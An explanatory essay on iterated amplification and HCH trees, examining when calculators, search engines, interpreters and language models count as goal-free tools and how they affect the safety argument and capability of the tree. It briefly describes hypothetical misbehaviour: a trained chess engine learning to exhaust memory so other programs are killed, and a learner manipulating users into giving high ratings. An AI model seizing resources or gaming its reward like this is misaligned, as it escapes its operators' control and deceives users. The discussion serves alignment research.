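# Tools as goal-free components in iterated amplification and HCH trees

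## Iterated amplification, HCH and the place of tools in them

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people find too hard both to do and to judge. Paul Christiano developed it in a series of essays and, with two colleagues at OpenAI, published a small test of it in 2018. A person who can answer easy questions splits a harder one among several copies of a model and combines their answers. The model then learns to give the group's answer in a single step. The improved model makes the group more capable, and the cycle repeats. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised end point, an unbounded tree of people who can each put questions to copies of themselves that have the same help.

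Such a tree can include tools as well as people and models. Someone answering a question may use a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter, and these can often do work that would otherwise go to a copy. Whether this substitution matters for safety depends on the scheme's assumptions about each helper.

Iterated amplification addresses the problem of getting a training signal, a measure of how well the learner did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but neither can judge an economic policy or the security of a large computer network without waiting years to see the results. The usual solution is to train on a proxy, something measurable that tends to go along with what one wants, but hard optimisation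 of a proxy can go badly wrong. For example, a learner that maximises reported user satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Amplification is meant to avoid an explicit proxy by leaving the idea of a good answer implicit in how a person splits up questions and combines the parts.

### From a weak policy to a stronger one

A policy, in this literature, is a mapping from inputs to outputs. In *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano 2019, first posted in October 2016), Christiano asks for a procedure that uses a policy A to implement a better policy, A⁺. "Better" means roughly that we would be at least as happy with A⁺ in any situation likely to come up, and happier in some. A⁺ may take longer to run than A. He supposes that A runs in one second and allows A⁺ a day, during which a person may run many copies of A, have them talk to each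 other, or just think.

His worked example is much smaller. A person has twenty seconds and a question-answering system A, and wants to know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A can't answer this directly, so the person asks how to quantify water-solubility. A answers that one measures how much of the substance will dissolve in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks separately how much salt and how much sugar will dissolve in a litre of water, and A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. Dividing 2,000 by 360 gives about 5.6, so the person replies that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt. A⁺'s answer is defined as whatever answer the person has when the time runs out, so A⁺ can now answer a question that A could not.

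All the chemistry in this exchange came from A. The person chose the questions and did one division, and each of the three subquestions made sense without the original question.

Because A⁺ is slow and expensive, the scheme uses distillation, which trains one fast model to reproduce what the slow system does. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, gives the loop in pseudocode: start with a random model A, then repeatedly replace A with Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where H is the human. She compares it to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program in which a neural network suggests moves, a tree search looks ahead from those suggestions to find better ones, and the network then trains to predict the search's choices. The search amplifies the network, and training distils the search's results back into it, until further searching no longer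 improves on the network's moves. AlphaGo Zero's amplifier is a fixed algorithm, whereas in Christiano's scheme a person fills that role and decides case by case what to ask.

Cotra's example is a personal assistant. H first trains a model, A[0], to schedule meetings and write emails about as well as H would. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it is fast and H can run many copies of it. One copy looks for a slot for the client's recurring team meetings, another arranges lunch, a third balances the client's budget, and H combines the results into decisions better than H could have made alone. The next model, A[1], learns to reproduce those decisions quickly. H then repeats the process with copies of A[1].

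The 2018 experiment starts with a model X that answers at random. Christiano and colleagues have H take a question Q, ask X a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and then answer Q. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to imitate H's part of the work, so that H does not have to answer every training question. H′ and X then answer new questions together, and X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers. All of these steps run in parallel. At first X's answers are noise, and H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns those easy answers, which lets H answer slightly harder questions, so the answers X trains on stay slightly better than those it can give alone.

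One of the five toy tasks illustrates a single step. The model is given a permutation σ, a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items, and has to say where item x ends up after k applications. The decomposition roughly halves k. For five applications, H asks X where x lands after two and gets y, then asks X where y lands after two more and gets z. H then needs to know where a single application sends z. This is a "primitive question" in the paper's terminology, so H immediately receives the correct answer without asking X. The first experimental version of the scheme therefore already mixed calls to copies with calls to a plain lookup.

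X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task, while ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of examples. But H was a hand-written algorithm throughout, and the paper acknowledges that its results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The method also discards the decomposition after training, so X learns to give the answers the group would have given but may reach them in a completely different way.

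Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, describes it as a common misconception that distillation simply means imitation. On Zhu's account, imitation mostly gives the new model a starting point. Most of the safety case rests on reinforcement learning, in which the amplified system helps set the reward, and on random audits, in which it questions the new model closely about its reasoning. After each round, the new model is stronger than A but much weaker than A⁺, so A⁺ can still check it. The audits are meant to preserve corrigibility, which is honest cooperation with the people in charge, including when they correct or stop the system. An unwanted aim could therefore get in through the training or through the joint work of the copies, in which tools take part.

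### HCH, strong HCH and meta-execution

The number of people a model stands in for grows quickly. A commenter on Cotra's summary worked through the case where the first model is useless and the person always consults two copies of the latest one. After n rounds of perfect imitation, the model stands in for 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty.

In an appendix to *Capability amplification*, Christiano follows the sequence to its limit. The sequence starts from the empty policy ∅, which outputs nothing. Its amplification ∅⁺ is a computation that uses only H. The next policy, ∅⁺⁺, uses H and ∅⁺, but ∅⁺ consists only of calls to H, so ∅⁺⁺ can also be written using only H. The same substitution works at every later stage. Under what he calls "simple ergodicity assumptions", the sequence converges to a fixed point Ω, a policy that further amplification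 doesn't change. Nobody could compute Ω, but its description is short because it requires only H and the amplification procedure.

Ω is very similar to HCH, which Christiano defines directly. In his definition, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. In the resulting tree, a node is one person or model working on one question with limited time and context. An agent copy is a node that another node calls to answer a subquestion, and it has the same abilities and dispositions as its caller. The composite system is the whole tree and any tools it uses.

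Chess is the clearest example of what the recursion can do. In Christiano's *implementing our considered judgment*, an earlier essay with the same idea under another name, someone wants to know whether White wins from a given position. They ask about every position one move later. Whoever receives those questions does the same, until the questions reach checkmate, where anyone can see the result. With enough copies and some care about drawn games, the answer at the top is perfect, even though nobody in the tree has to be good at chess. Most questions break up far less neatly, such as Christiano's own example, "How could I best get to the moon?" He hopes the method would still be powerful there, and gives reasons.

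In plain or "weak" HCH, a copy answers one question and is then gone. In strong HCH, a node can ask the same copy follow-up questions, and its messages can contain pointers to other agents. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that gathered evidence on whether such schemes could work, describes the mechanics. Creating an agent gives the person a pointer, say @1. Sending @1 a message returns a reply and a new pointer, @2, to the agent as it is after the exchange. @1 still points to the agent that has not seen the message, so the person can continue the conversation or start it afresh. The names cause some confusion because most people use "HCH" for the weak form, while Christiano came to use it for the strong one. One critic on LessWrong objected that the obvious strategy in strong HCH is to keep returning to one copy, so the problem is no longer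 divided into small separate questions.

Meta-execution, for a time Christiano's preferred amplification procedure, adds a level of indirection to strong HCH. The tree starts with a question about what an agent in a given state should do on receiving a given input, rather than with the question one wants answered. The state and the input are given as pointers, and a node must follow a pointer to see its contents, so each node sees only a few messages at a time. A node can look at another part of the message tree, create an agent, send an agent a message, or reply. In a version with a budget, looking and sending use up a node's budget, and the node must give part of its budget to every agent it calls. The top-level reply specifies what the whole system should output and what its next state should be.

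### Where the tools sit

Tools were part of the idea from the beginning. In *implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines spending a few days on a question with a special oracle, which returns his own considered judgment on any other question. He also has "the normal tools", which he lists as reasoning, programming, experimentation and conversation. The list is loose, since conversation includes consulting a friend, who has plans and loyalties of their own, and nobody worried about goals would class a friend with a compiler. Christiano had no need to separate them at this stage because he was defining what a person would conclude with plenty of help, and he held the person and their surroundings fixed.

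He kept the habit in *Capability amplification*, where the person with the salt question may use A "or any other tools at our disposal". The appendix that derives Ω then includes the tools in the definition of H, which from there on means the input-output behaviour of a human plus all the tools at their disposal other than A.

Another appendix gives programs a larger role, in a scheme that Christiano calls universal amplification. The agents share a large external memory, and any of them can take the action "execute [P]", which runs a program P against the memory and shows the agent the value that P returns. The leader, the agent at the top, can also tell the system to output whatever action a program returns, instead of writing out an action itself. A program can thus determine what the composite system does without any agent reading the result first.

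Cotra describes tools more briefly. In her account, H uses calls to A[0] "along with other tools such as external memory", and the amplified system consists of H, many copies of A[0] and "aids". She does not say what else might count as an aid.

The case for safety is inductive: H is trustworthy, a group of trustworthy agents working under H is trustworthy, training carries this over to the next model, and the argument repeats. If H is defined to include the tools, the argument assumes from the start that they are harmless, and no later step checks this. That assumption seems reasonable for a pocket calculator. But if the tool is a code interpreter with a network connection, "H is trustworthy" is a claim about the person and the machine together, and knowing the person well does not establish it. The substitution that leads to Ω also copies the assumption to every node, because each node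 has whatever H has. In the two-copy tree, a search engine on Hugh's desk is on 1,023 desks after ten rounds.

Cotra's list of properties that the scheme seems to need shows the same gap. Distillation must preserve alignment, and so must amplification when it starts from an aligned agent. The remaining property, the only one that mentions tools, concerns capability. It requires that some human experts be able to improve themselves without limit by using "AI assistants and tools". Cotra was aware of the gap, however, because her opening paragraph says that the overall system will stay aligned provided that its non-learned components, "such as search or logic", are also built to preserve alignment. She does not explain how the people building those components would do this.

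In universal amplification, by contrast, running programs is part of the procedure that connects the agents, so Cotra's requirement on amplification would cover it. Someone would have to show that a tree whose nodes can execute arbitrary programs does not introduce misaligned optimisation. If the same interpreter is placed inside H, nobody has to show this. That is troubling for a safety argument, because the interpreter can do the same things in either place.

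There is also a limit to how many copies can be replaced before the result is no longer HCH. In a forum exchange about the scheme, one participant asked whether every amplification procedure approximates HCH to some depth, and the answer was no. A procedure that lets each agent ask one subagent one question approximates a chain of people, with no branching. A procedure that calls no subagents and only supplies the agent with more facts looks nothing like HCH. By that standard, a person alone with an excellent search engine has been amplified in a sense, but there is no tree, and so we lose any reassurance that comes from the tree being made of copies of a trusted person. The cases worth arguing about are those in which some calls go to copies and others to tools.

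The salt and sugar example can be turned into a mixed case. A reference table supplies the 360 grams and the 2 kilograms, a calculator does the division, and only the question of how one quantifies solubility still goes to a copy of A. The person reads the same words and figures as before and gives the same reply. A tool here is a component whose output depends on the call it receives and is not selected for its later effects. The solubility table fits this definition well because it gives the same answer to the same call and changes nothing else. A shared memory that any node can write to fits less clearly.

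Replacing a call to a copy of A with a call to a tool such as the table removes whatever dispositions training gave the copy, including any that nobody intended. But some tools also let a person do more than ask questions. A person with a code interpreter can start processes that a person with a thousand advisers who only answer questions cannot.

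## What makes a component a tool and not an agent

A component of the tree is a tool if it returns the same output for the same call whatever effects that output will have later, and an agent if different effects would change what it returns. A calculator that divides 2,000 by 360 shows 5.6 whether the result is used in a school exercise or to decide whether a salt mine closes. A friend who works at the mine might change the figure in the second case.

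Taken literally, this test is too easy to pass. An output's effects come after it, so the component can't react to them directly when producing it, and a trained model with frozen weights returns whatever those weights determine. Suppose a company trains a model to write headlines, rewards it for clicks and then freezes it. The frozen model writes the same headline for the same article no matter who will read it. But if readers had clicked on different things during training, training would have produced a different model and different headlines. So the comparison also has to cover the process that produced the component. One keeps the calls the same, changes what the outputs lead to throughout that process, and checks whether the finished component returns something different. A planning program can fail the test without any training if it predicts what readers will do with each possible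 answer and returns the one whose consequences score best.

A calculator is still a tool even though customers would stop buying one that got divisions wrong, because anyone can mark a division right or wrong without knowing what the customer did with it. For a trained component, it helps to ask what the trainers had to look at to score an output. The output's later effects helped to shape the component if the trainers had to wait and see how people reacted, but could not have done so if the call, the output and a fixed record of the facts were enough.

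A component can answer questions about the effects of its own answers without being an agent. For example, a model that forecasts how a market will respond to its forecast should answer differently if the market would respond differently, because the correct answer has changed. The model would be an agent if it favoured one of two equally accurate forecasts because of what publishing that forecast would cause. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness in much the same way, as breaking a symmetry between outcomes by preferring one of them, all else being equal.

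### Strength, simplicity, determinism and search

A ten-line program shows website visitors one of two headlines, counts the clicks, and from then on shows whichever headline has the higher click rate. It is weak, simple and deterministic, and it does almost no searching, but it fails the test because the same request gets a different headline if readers react differently. A modern chess engine beats every human player, is far too complicated to read in an afternoon, may choose at random between equally good moves, and searches millions of positions. Yet what happens in the room after it names a move has no obvious influence on its choice.

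A weaker component can do less harm, but that is a separate matter from whether it is a tool or an agent. Bengio and colleagues distinguish three "pillars" of agency: affordances (the ability to act on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that people might safely operate a narrow agent, such as self-driving car software, if its abilities are limited enough. The headline program has a goal of sorts but too little intelligence to be dangerous.

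Simplicity is useful mainly as evidence. A person can read ten lines of code in a minute and find the variable that stores the clicks, but nobody can read a billion weights that way. A tool doesn't have to be deterministic. A program that estimates the area of a lake by picking random points on a map gives a slightly different figure each time, so one has to compare the spread of its answers, which is the same whatever the figure is used for.

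Search causes the most confusion, because a search picks the best of many candidates, and that sounds like wanting something. It depends on what the score measures. A chess engine scores positions on a board. A program that searched through sales letters and scored each one by the money it would bring in would be an agent, even if it used the same search algorithm. (Passing the test doesn't guarantee good answers, since a strong search will also find whatever errors the score contains.)

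Bengio and colleagues call a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They treat the game as the AI's environment. But in a tree, the position, the rules and the request for a winning move are all part of the question, so choosing winning moves is just answering the question correctly.

Another of their examples is harder to classify. They say that a classifier trained in the standard way to assign probabilities has no goal, but one that artificially gives a class double weight has a preference. A hospital might do this for tumours because missing one is worse than a false alarm. The weight then reflects knowledge of later effects, but the designers set it once, and nothing the classifier's outputs cause can change it afterwards. If the designers state the weighting as part of the question, the classifier looks like a tool again.

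### Functional and stateful tools

A component can pass the test and still change things when a node calls it. A functional tool returns the same answer to the same call and changes nothing outside the tree. A call to a stateful tool changes the outside world or some state that later calls encounter.

Ought makes this distinction in its taxonomy of amplification schemes, where each worker has 15 minutes for a task. Queries to Google or Wikipedia are probably functional enough, provided that the information changes slowly compared with the time needed to solve the problem. The designers can then give every node a function that fetches it. A conversation with a user is different because each message changes the situation, and so is a computer that keeps its state for longer than one worker's 15 minutes. If every node could type at that computer, the nodes would interfere with each other. For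 example, one might delete a file that another was about to read.

The same search engine can therefore count as a tool for some queries and not for others. The solubility of salt will not change while the tree runs, but a share price will if the tree runs for a day.

Ought also mentions caching, which means saving each response and reusing it when the same input comes up again. This suggests a quick way to tell the two kinds of tool apart, by asking whether a stored response would work as well as a new call. It would for a Wikipedia query, but reusing the reply to "send this email" would not send another email.

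Christiano designed meta-execution to prevent nodes from interfering with each other in this way by making every message and agent immutable. If a node asks for a sorted version of a list, it gets a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the old one. He chose this because programs that change their memory as they run depend on conventions about who may change what and when, and these conventions differ from program to program. A node that could change shared data would need to know the conventions for the whole tree, so the designers would have to build them into the first agent and then keep them. If nothing changes, a node needs to know only what makes an answer accurate and helpful. Ought similarly says that each worker should return whatever is most helpful to the agent that called it. That instruction becomes much less clear once a worker can alter distant parts of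 the tree without going through its caller.

Ought offers two ways to fit a stateful tool into such a scheme. One is a resource pointer, written &1, which no node can copy. A node that passes &1 to a subagent loses it. Sending a message to &1 uses it up, and the reply comes with a new pointer, &2. So only one node at a time can type at the computer, and each action starts from the state the last one left. By contrast, a node can reuse a pointer to an agent copy any number of times.

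The other way is indirection. The question at the top of the tree becomes what message to send next, given a transcript of the dialogue. The tree produces the message, the outside world responds, and the whole computation runs again with a longer transcript. Rerunning everything takes a lot of computation, but a system that tracks which parts depended on the transcript can redo only those parts. Both arrangements keep the nodes from interfering with each other, but they don't limit what the node holding &1 may type.

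Being stateful doesn't make something an agent either. A shared notebook's output depends on the request and on what the nodes have already written in it, so the test for such tools has to hold both the call and the stored contents fixed. The frozen headline writer is the reverse case. It gives the same answer to the same call and changes nothing when a node calls it, but training selected it for how its headlines affect readers.

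### From a calculator to a language model

The test gives a clear answer for some components, and for others only once we know how somebody built them.

| Component | What it optimises | Over what domain | Does the test settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Nothing | The numbers in the call | Yes, it is a tool |
| Lookup table | Nothing | Its stored entries | Yes, it is a tool |
| Proof checker | Nothing; it compares each step with fixed rules | Formal proofs | Yes, it is a tool |
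| Chess engine | Its estimate of the chance of winning | Moves and positions on the board | Yes for a fixed program; for one that learns, it depends on the training set-up |
| Search engine with a trained ranking | Whatever score its engineers fitted the ranking to | The pages in its index | Only when we know the score |
| Code interpreter | Nothing | Any program a node writes | Yes for the interpreter, but not for the program |
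| Language model used only to predict | Accuracy in predicting text | Possible continuations of a text | It is a tool if no later training rewarded its effects, though it can imitate agents |

The first three cases are straightforward, except that the people who filled in a lookup table may have had purposes of their own. A correctly written proof checker's verdict depends only on whether each step follows, even if the person who submitted the proof had every reason to cheat.

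To apply the test to a search engine, one has to know how the engineers fitted its ranking, and most users don't. Suppose the engineers fitted it to people's ratings of how well each page matched each query. The raters needed to see only the query and the page. If the engineers instead fitted it to clicks or time spent on the site, they selected the ranking for getting those reactions, and the engine fails the test for the same reason as the headline program. Both engines might return the same page on the solubility of salt, so users couldn't tell them apart from a few sample queries.

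A code interpreter easily qualifies as a tool because its output follows from the program and the state of the machine, whatever anyone does with the result. This is only partly reassuring, since the program it runs can itself be an agent. The interpreter also keeps state between calls unless each call gets a fresh machine with no connection to anything else. Ought's list of formats for a node's workspace includes computational notebooks and whole virtual machines with a desktop, so stateful interpreters were an option from early on.

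### Could a chess search come to favour its own machine?

In one forum exchange about goal-directed AI, the participants disagreed over whether even a chess engine ignores everything outside the board. Those who thought it does pointed out that chess and Go programs had become superhuman and had found plans that no human would, yet nobody had seen one kill other processes on its computer to free up resources for a better game. A theory of goal-directedness that can't explain this didn't seem very useful to them. They argued that a tree search would never find this strategy, though a program produced by evolutionary methods might.

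A reply described how AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, could learn behavior that shuts down other programs. If the search tree grows until the computer runs out of memory, the operating system shuts down a program to free some up, and it may not pick the one that caused the shortage. The commenter had seen this happen on Linux. With other programs gone, the search has more memory, covers more of the game and evaluates positions more accurately. Training reinforces whatever led to better evaluations, so the network could learn to widen its search early in the game until memory ran out, then use the freed memory for the rest of the game. It could learn this without representing the other programs.

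The commenter based the story on an evolved tic-tac-toe program that learned to crash its rivals by creating a huge board. The chess version works only if the memory limit is missing or faulty, and the commenter granted that in AlphaZero the benefit might look like noise. A variant in which the network directly controls how the tree grows would be more likely to learn to exploit it.

The sceptics answered that the story depended on details of memory management, which nobody would have checked because of a theorem about goals. They said a programmer who thought about memory could prevent the problem with a simple cap. They thought an hour spent reading the source code was worth several hours of philosophy. Others worried about the opposite mistake of judging a powerful process safe because it doesn't look like the kind we think of as dangerous. One of them suggested that the behaviour might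 take longer to appear than anyone had let the programs run. A sceptic replied by asking what mechanism would ever make Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, start doing this.

I think both sides are right about different programs.

 

An engine with fixed rules for scoring positions may search deeper if a shutdown elsewhere on the machine frees memory, but nothing in the program makes it favour moves that would cause another shutdown. The component in the AlphaZero story fails the test, because if the operating system shut down the chess program itself instead of its neighbours, training would produce a different network, which could choose differently in the same position. The story is hypothetical, and a memory limit would break the loop, but it means that knowing a component was "trained only to win at chess" is not enough to apply the test, because the training hardware also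 matters.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues (2025) classify a language model trained only to model human text as not goal-directed. Developers usually add goals afterwards through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people rate highly. Even without this training, if a prompt describes an agent and its goals, the model will write what that agent would plausibly do next. Adding a program that carries out each step and feeds the result back to the model turns the predictor into an agent.

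The paper's alternative is the Scientist AI, a system designed to be non-agentic from the outset. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which takes a question X and a possible answer Y and estimates the probability of Y given X. The system is supposed to learn what is true, unlike an ordinary language model, which learns what people tend to write. It treats the truth of a claim as one hidden cause of someone writing it, so it can assign a probability of one to someone having written that the Earth is flat and a probability close to zero to the claim itself.

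Bengio and colleagues claim that this design eliminates goal-directedness and greatly reduces affordances, since the system can only report probabilities. Training uses a fixed set of data and changes only the model's parameters, with no feedback from the world. The training objective has a single best solution, the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability implied by the prior beliefs and the data. At that solution, the system cannot choose a different answer for the sake of its effects. It keeps no memory between queries, and a query can stipulate that its answer will have no influence on the world. A theory that encodes a hidden agenda would also need a longer description, and ten extra bits cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024.

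The same paper describes several ways for agency to return. If training rewarded long-term accuracy, a good strategy might be to make the world more predictable. Some forecasts make themselves true, so several answers can be correct and something has to pick one. When a question assumes something impossible, any answer satisfies the training objective. Asking the system for plans could also bring back the risks of instrumental goals, subgoals such as self-preservation that help with almost any other aim. These are arguments about a research plan rather than results from a finished system. Much of the case also depends on the network finding the single best solution, which a real network would only approximate.

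A follow-up makes the idea precise. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call for "consequence-invariant" training. Such training may penalise a predictor for being wrong about the future, but may never select it for what its predictions bring about. For the formal version, let σ be any way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probabilities. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

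Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

If two futures differ only by such a swap, the predictor must treat them alike. The paper proves that the Bayesian posterior has this property. A half-trained predictor generally won't, because its errors are asymmetric, so the requirement applies to the training process instead. Swapping the futures must not change how likely training is to move from one predictor to the next.

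For example, suppose a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of a move up is whatever the predictor announces, as long as that lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in this range makes itself true, so requiring accuracy doesn't stop the predictor from steering the counter. Let b(z) be the announced chance of a move up from position z, minus one half. Invariance under swapping up and down everywhere requires b(−z) = −b(z). This prevents the predictor from pushing the counter towards +5 from both sides, because b(3) and b(−3) would both have to be positive. But it still allows the predictor to push the counter towards 0 from both sides.

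Bengio and colleagues describe the property as a specification, not a practical black-box test. The property also does not rule out training arriving at a dangerous predictor by accident. Their main theorem bounds the probability of this by C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Assuming C is finite, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Nobody can compute either number directly in practice, so any reassurance from the theorem depends on informal arguments that both are small.

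In this design, the Scaffold, the code that calls the Predictor and decides what to release, must still choose between self-fulfilling forecasts, and the paper requires it to follow explicit, audited criteria. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also locates the problem in the Scaffold and proposes a search that always ends at one canonical answer, which would leave the Scaffold no discretion. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that if a Scaffold also calls an untrusted agent, the resulting system may be an agent even though the Predictor is not.

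## What a tool adds to the capability of a tree

A tool can do a computation more efficiently than nodes can, avoid mistakes that nodes would make, and supply facts that no node knows. A calculator offers only the first two benefits. These are easy to confuse with the third, because all three can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

### Multiplying 351 by 5,019

Ought explains recursion with a multiplication problem. The top node receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?" It asks one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 50 × 5019, and gets back 1,505,700 and 250,950. It then asks a third copy to add these two numbers and the remaining 5,019. That copy returns 1,761,669, which the top node gives as its answer.

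A calculator reduces the tree from four nodes to one, which types in the two numbers and copies out the result. At Ought's 15 minutes per worker, this saves up to 45 minutes of human work.

Using the calculator also removes three chances to make a mistake. If each node independently goes wrong 1% of the time, any mistake spoils the final answer, and the calculator never fails, then the four-node tree is right with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%, while the single node with the calculator is right 99% of the time. The single node can still make errors such as typing 5091 for 5019, in which case the calculator would correctly multiply the mistyped number and return 1,786,941.

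The difference is small here, but it grows quickly with the size of the tree. A tree of 1,000 such nodes is right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0043%. If tools take over half the calls, 500 nodes remain and the probability rises to about 0.66%, which is 150 times higher but still too low to be useful. To be right nine times out of ten, the tree could keep only ten nodes that fail at this rate, so tools would have to take over the other 990 calls.

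Real trees can tolerate more errors, since a node that gets an absurd answer may notice and ask again. Ought worries that workers who use a wrong response may not be careful enough to catch it, and concludes that an amplification scheme has to amplify reliability along with capability.

*Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), Ought's guide to writing such trees as programs around the language model GPT-3, gives an example in which 16 people share eight dozen cookies and the question is how many each person gets. The model read a correct four-step solution and estimated the probability that each step was right. Its estimates were 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, which multiply to 0.18. The two lowest were for steps that require calculating 12 × 8 and 96 ÷ 16. If a calculator removed all doubt about those two steps, the product would be about 0.63.

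GPT-3 was also bad at doing arithmetic without a tool. Its answer to 578,921 × 12,312 was 7,223,849,252, about 1.3% too high. It gave the correct answer, 7,127,675,352, when a program first prompted it for the code to type into a Python interpreter and then showed it the output. For the value of $500 after 16 years at 3.7% compound interest, it gave more than a million dollars without Python and $894.19 with it.

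### What a tree could compute anyway

A tree without tools can do all of these sums. Ought points out that recursion and pointers, which let a node pass on data without reading it, are enough to compute anything a computer can. For example, a tree can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape and can run any program. Each node carries out one step and needs to see only the current cell of the tape. If every cell holds pointers to the cells on either side, the next node can move in either direction.

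A calculator or code interpreter doesn't extend what an unlimited tree could work out from the facts it starts with, but it lets the tree get there with far less work. A program with a million steps would take a million nodes, and at 15 minutes each that is 250,000 hours of work, or more than 28 years without a break. An interpreter needs a fraction of a second. If each node had a 1% error rate, the tree would also have no realistic chance of running the program correctly without the interpreter. Every real tree has limited resources, so an interpreter does change which questions it can answer.

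Universality also doesn't help much when nobody knows what program the nodes should carry out. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano imagines asking for a very good textbook on general relativity from copies of a person who has never seen calculus, each working for one day. Probably no copy could understand the theory in that time, so many copies would have to share the understanding and still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. He says this sounds like a hard problem. An interpreter could check the algebra but couldn't determine which equation should come next. A search engine could find an existing textbook, which might satisfy whoever asked, but this wouldn't work for a subject that has no textbook.

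### Reachable policies and obstructions

Christiano has a vocabulary for limits of this kind. He starts from a class 𝒜 of policies that we can implement efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can do. He writes A ⪰ B for "A is at least as good as B". A policy C is then reachable from A if

- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- there is some B in 𝒜 that is reachable from A and from which C is reachable.

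In other words, there is a chain of policies from A to C in which each is no better than the amplification of the one before. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from the empty policy ∅. (This is about which policies the scheme can produce, and should not be confused with the reachable outcomes of a finished system, meaning the results it could bring about.)

An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into a lower part 𝓛 and an upper part 𝓗 such that no policy in 𝓛 can be amplified into one at least as good as any policy in 𝓗. Every unreachable policy has a corresponding obstruction. Christiano hoped that research would eventually produce both an amplification procedure that reaches many policies and a matching obstruction proving that it can reach no more.

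A commenter on the essay found the definition less useful than it looks. It allows the chain to pass through a policy that is worse than the amplification just before it, and a worse policy may amplify better than a good one. It might know less chemistry but ask better questions, for example. But nobody has a method for choosing the right worse policy, so knowing that C is reachable doesn't tell us how to reach it.

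In Christiano's example of an obstruction, his brain encodes a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every finite sequence of bits. The only way to learn the value of f on a sequence is to read him the sequence, one bit per second, and hear his answer. Let N be the length of the amplification procedure in seconds, so N = 86,400 for a day-long procedure. Let 𝓛 be the set of policies that can be implemented with access to f on sequences of up to N bits.

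Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 means running the policy and consulting Christiano for at most N seconds. Access to f on sequences of up to N bits is enough to simulate both, so the amplified policy is also in 𝓛, as is every policy produced by repeating the procedure. But no policy in 𝓛 can evaluate f on a sequence of 86,401 bits, and most interesting classes 𝒜 will contain policies that can.

A calculator, a proof checker, or a code interpreter cut off from the rest of the world doesn't remove this obstruction, because one can reproduce its output without knowing any values of f. Since f is random, there is no rule for a program to discover. Saving old answers doesn't help either, because they all come from sessions of at most a day.

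A search engine removes part of the obstruction if someone has recorded information that a day's questioning could not reveal. Suppose Christiano sat through two days of bits and somebody published his answers. The tree could then look up f for those sequences, but for no others, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible sequences. Giving the procedure two days instead of one only raises N to 172,800. A brain scanner that could read f directly would remove the obstruction completely, but Christiano's assumption that one can only ask him rules this out.

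Whether the gap matters depends on what f encodes. If f is random bits, the gap doesn't matter, because any other random bits would do as well. If f encodes details of a person's values, Christiano thinks a policy without them could still account for people wanting to avoid terrible outcomes and stay in control, and could learn the rest later. He considers the gap worst when f encodes something useful for acting effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a policy that lacks it may lose out to one that has it. Retrieval is most valuable here, because much of the information that makes predictions accurate, from tide tables to company accounts, is already on record.

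The same difference appears in Ω, the limit of repeated amplification. Because H includes the person's tools, adding search changes H, and the resulting Ω can answer different questions. Adding a calculator also changes H, but an unlimited tree could already do the arithmetic.

Stuhlmüller and colleagues give a more ordinary example. In 2022, GPT-3 named Donald Trump as the current president of the United States because its training data was out of date. More copies of the model would not have fixed the error, since they would have had the same data. When a program added Google results to the prompt, the model answered Joe Biden. Search can only help if the information is available, however. When asked how many people went to the beach in San Francisco on a certain day, the model chose a sensible query about the weather, but no page had the number, and it replied that it couldn't find an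 exact answer.

Their question about the effect of creatine on cognition shows what happens when the tree consults only copies of the model. With no subquestions, the model's answer was that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. With one layer of subquestions, the evidence was "mixed", and with two it was "inconclusive". All three answers came from the same model's memory. The later ones seem more careful, but none of the extra nodes looked at a clinical trial.

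### Letting each node choose

The next step is to let a node decide when to use a tool. In the primer's version, the prompt lists three options (a web search, a Python computation and written-out reasoning), with a sentence on when each is helpful. A program reads how likely the model is to pick each option and runs the most likely one.

For the question "How many people live in Germany?", GPT-3 assigned a probability of 98.9% to searching. It assigned more than 99.9% to computing for the square root of 2⁸, and 99.3% to reasoning for whether transhumanism is desirable. The effects of climate change were less clear-cut, with 77% on search and 22% on reasoning. A node can choose the wrong method. If it reasons about Germany's population instead of looking it up, it gets no benefit from having the search engine.

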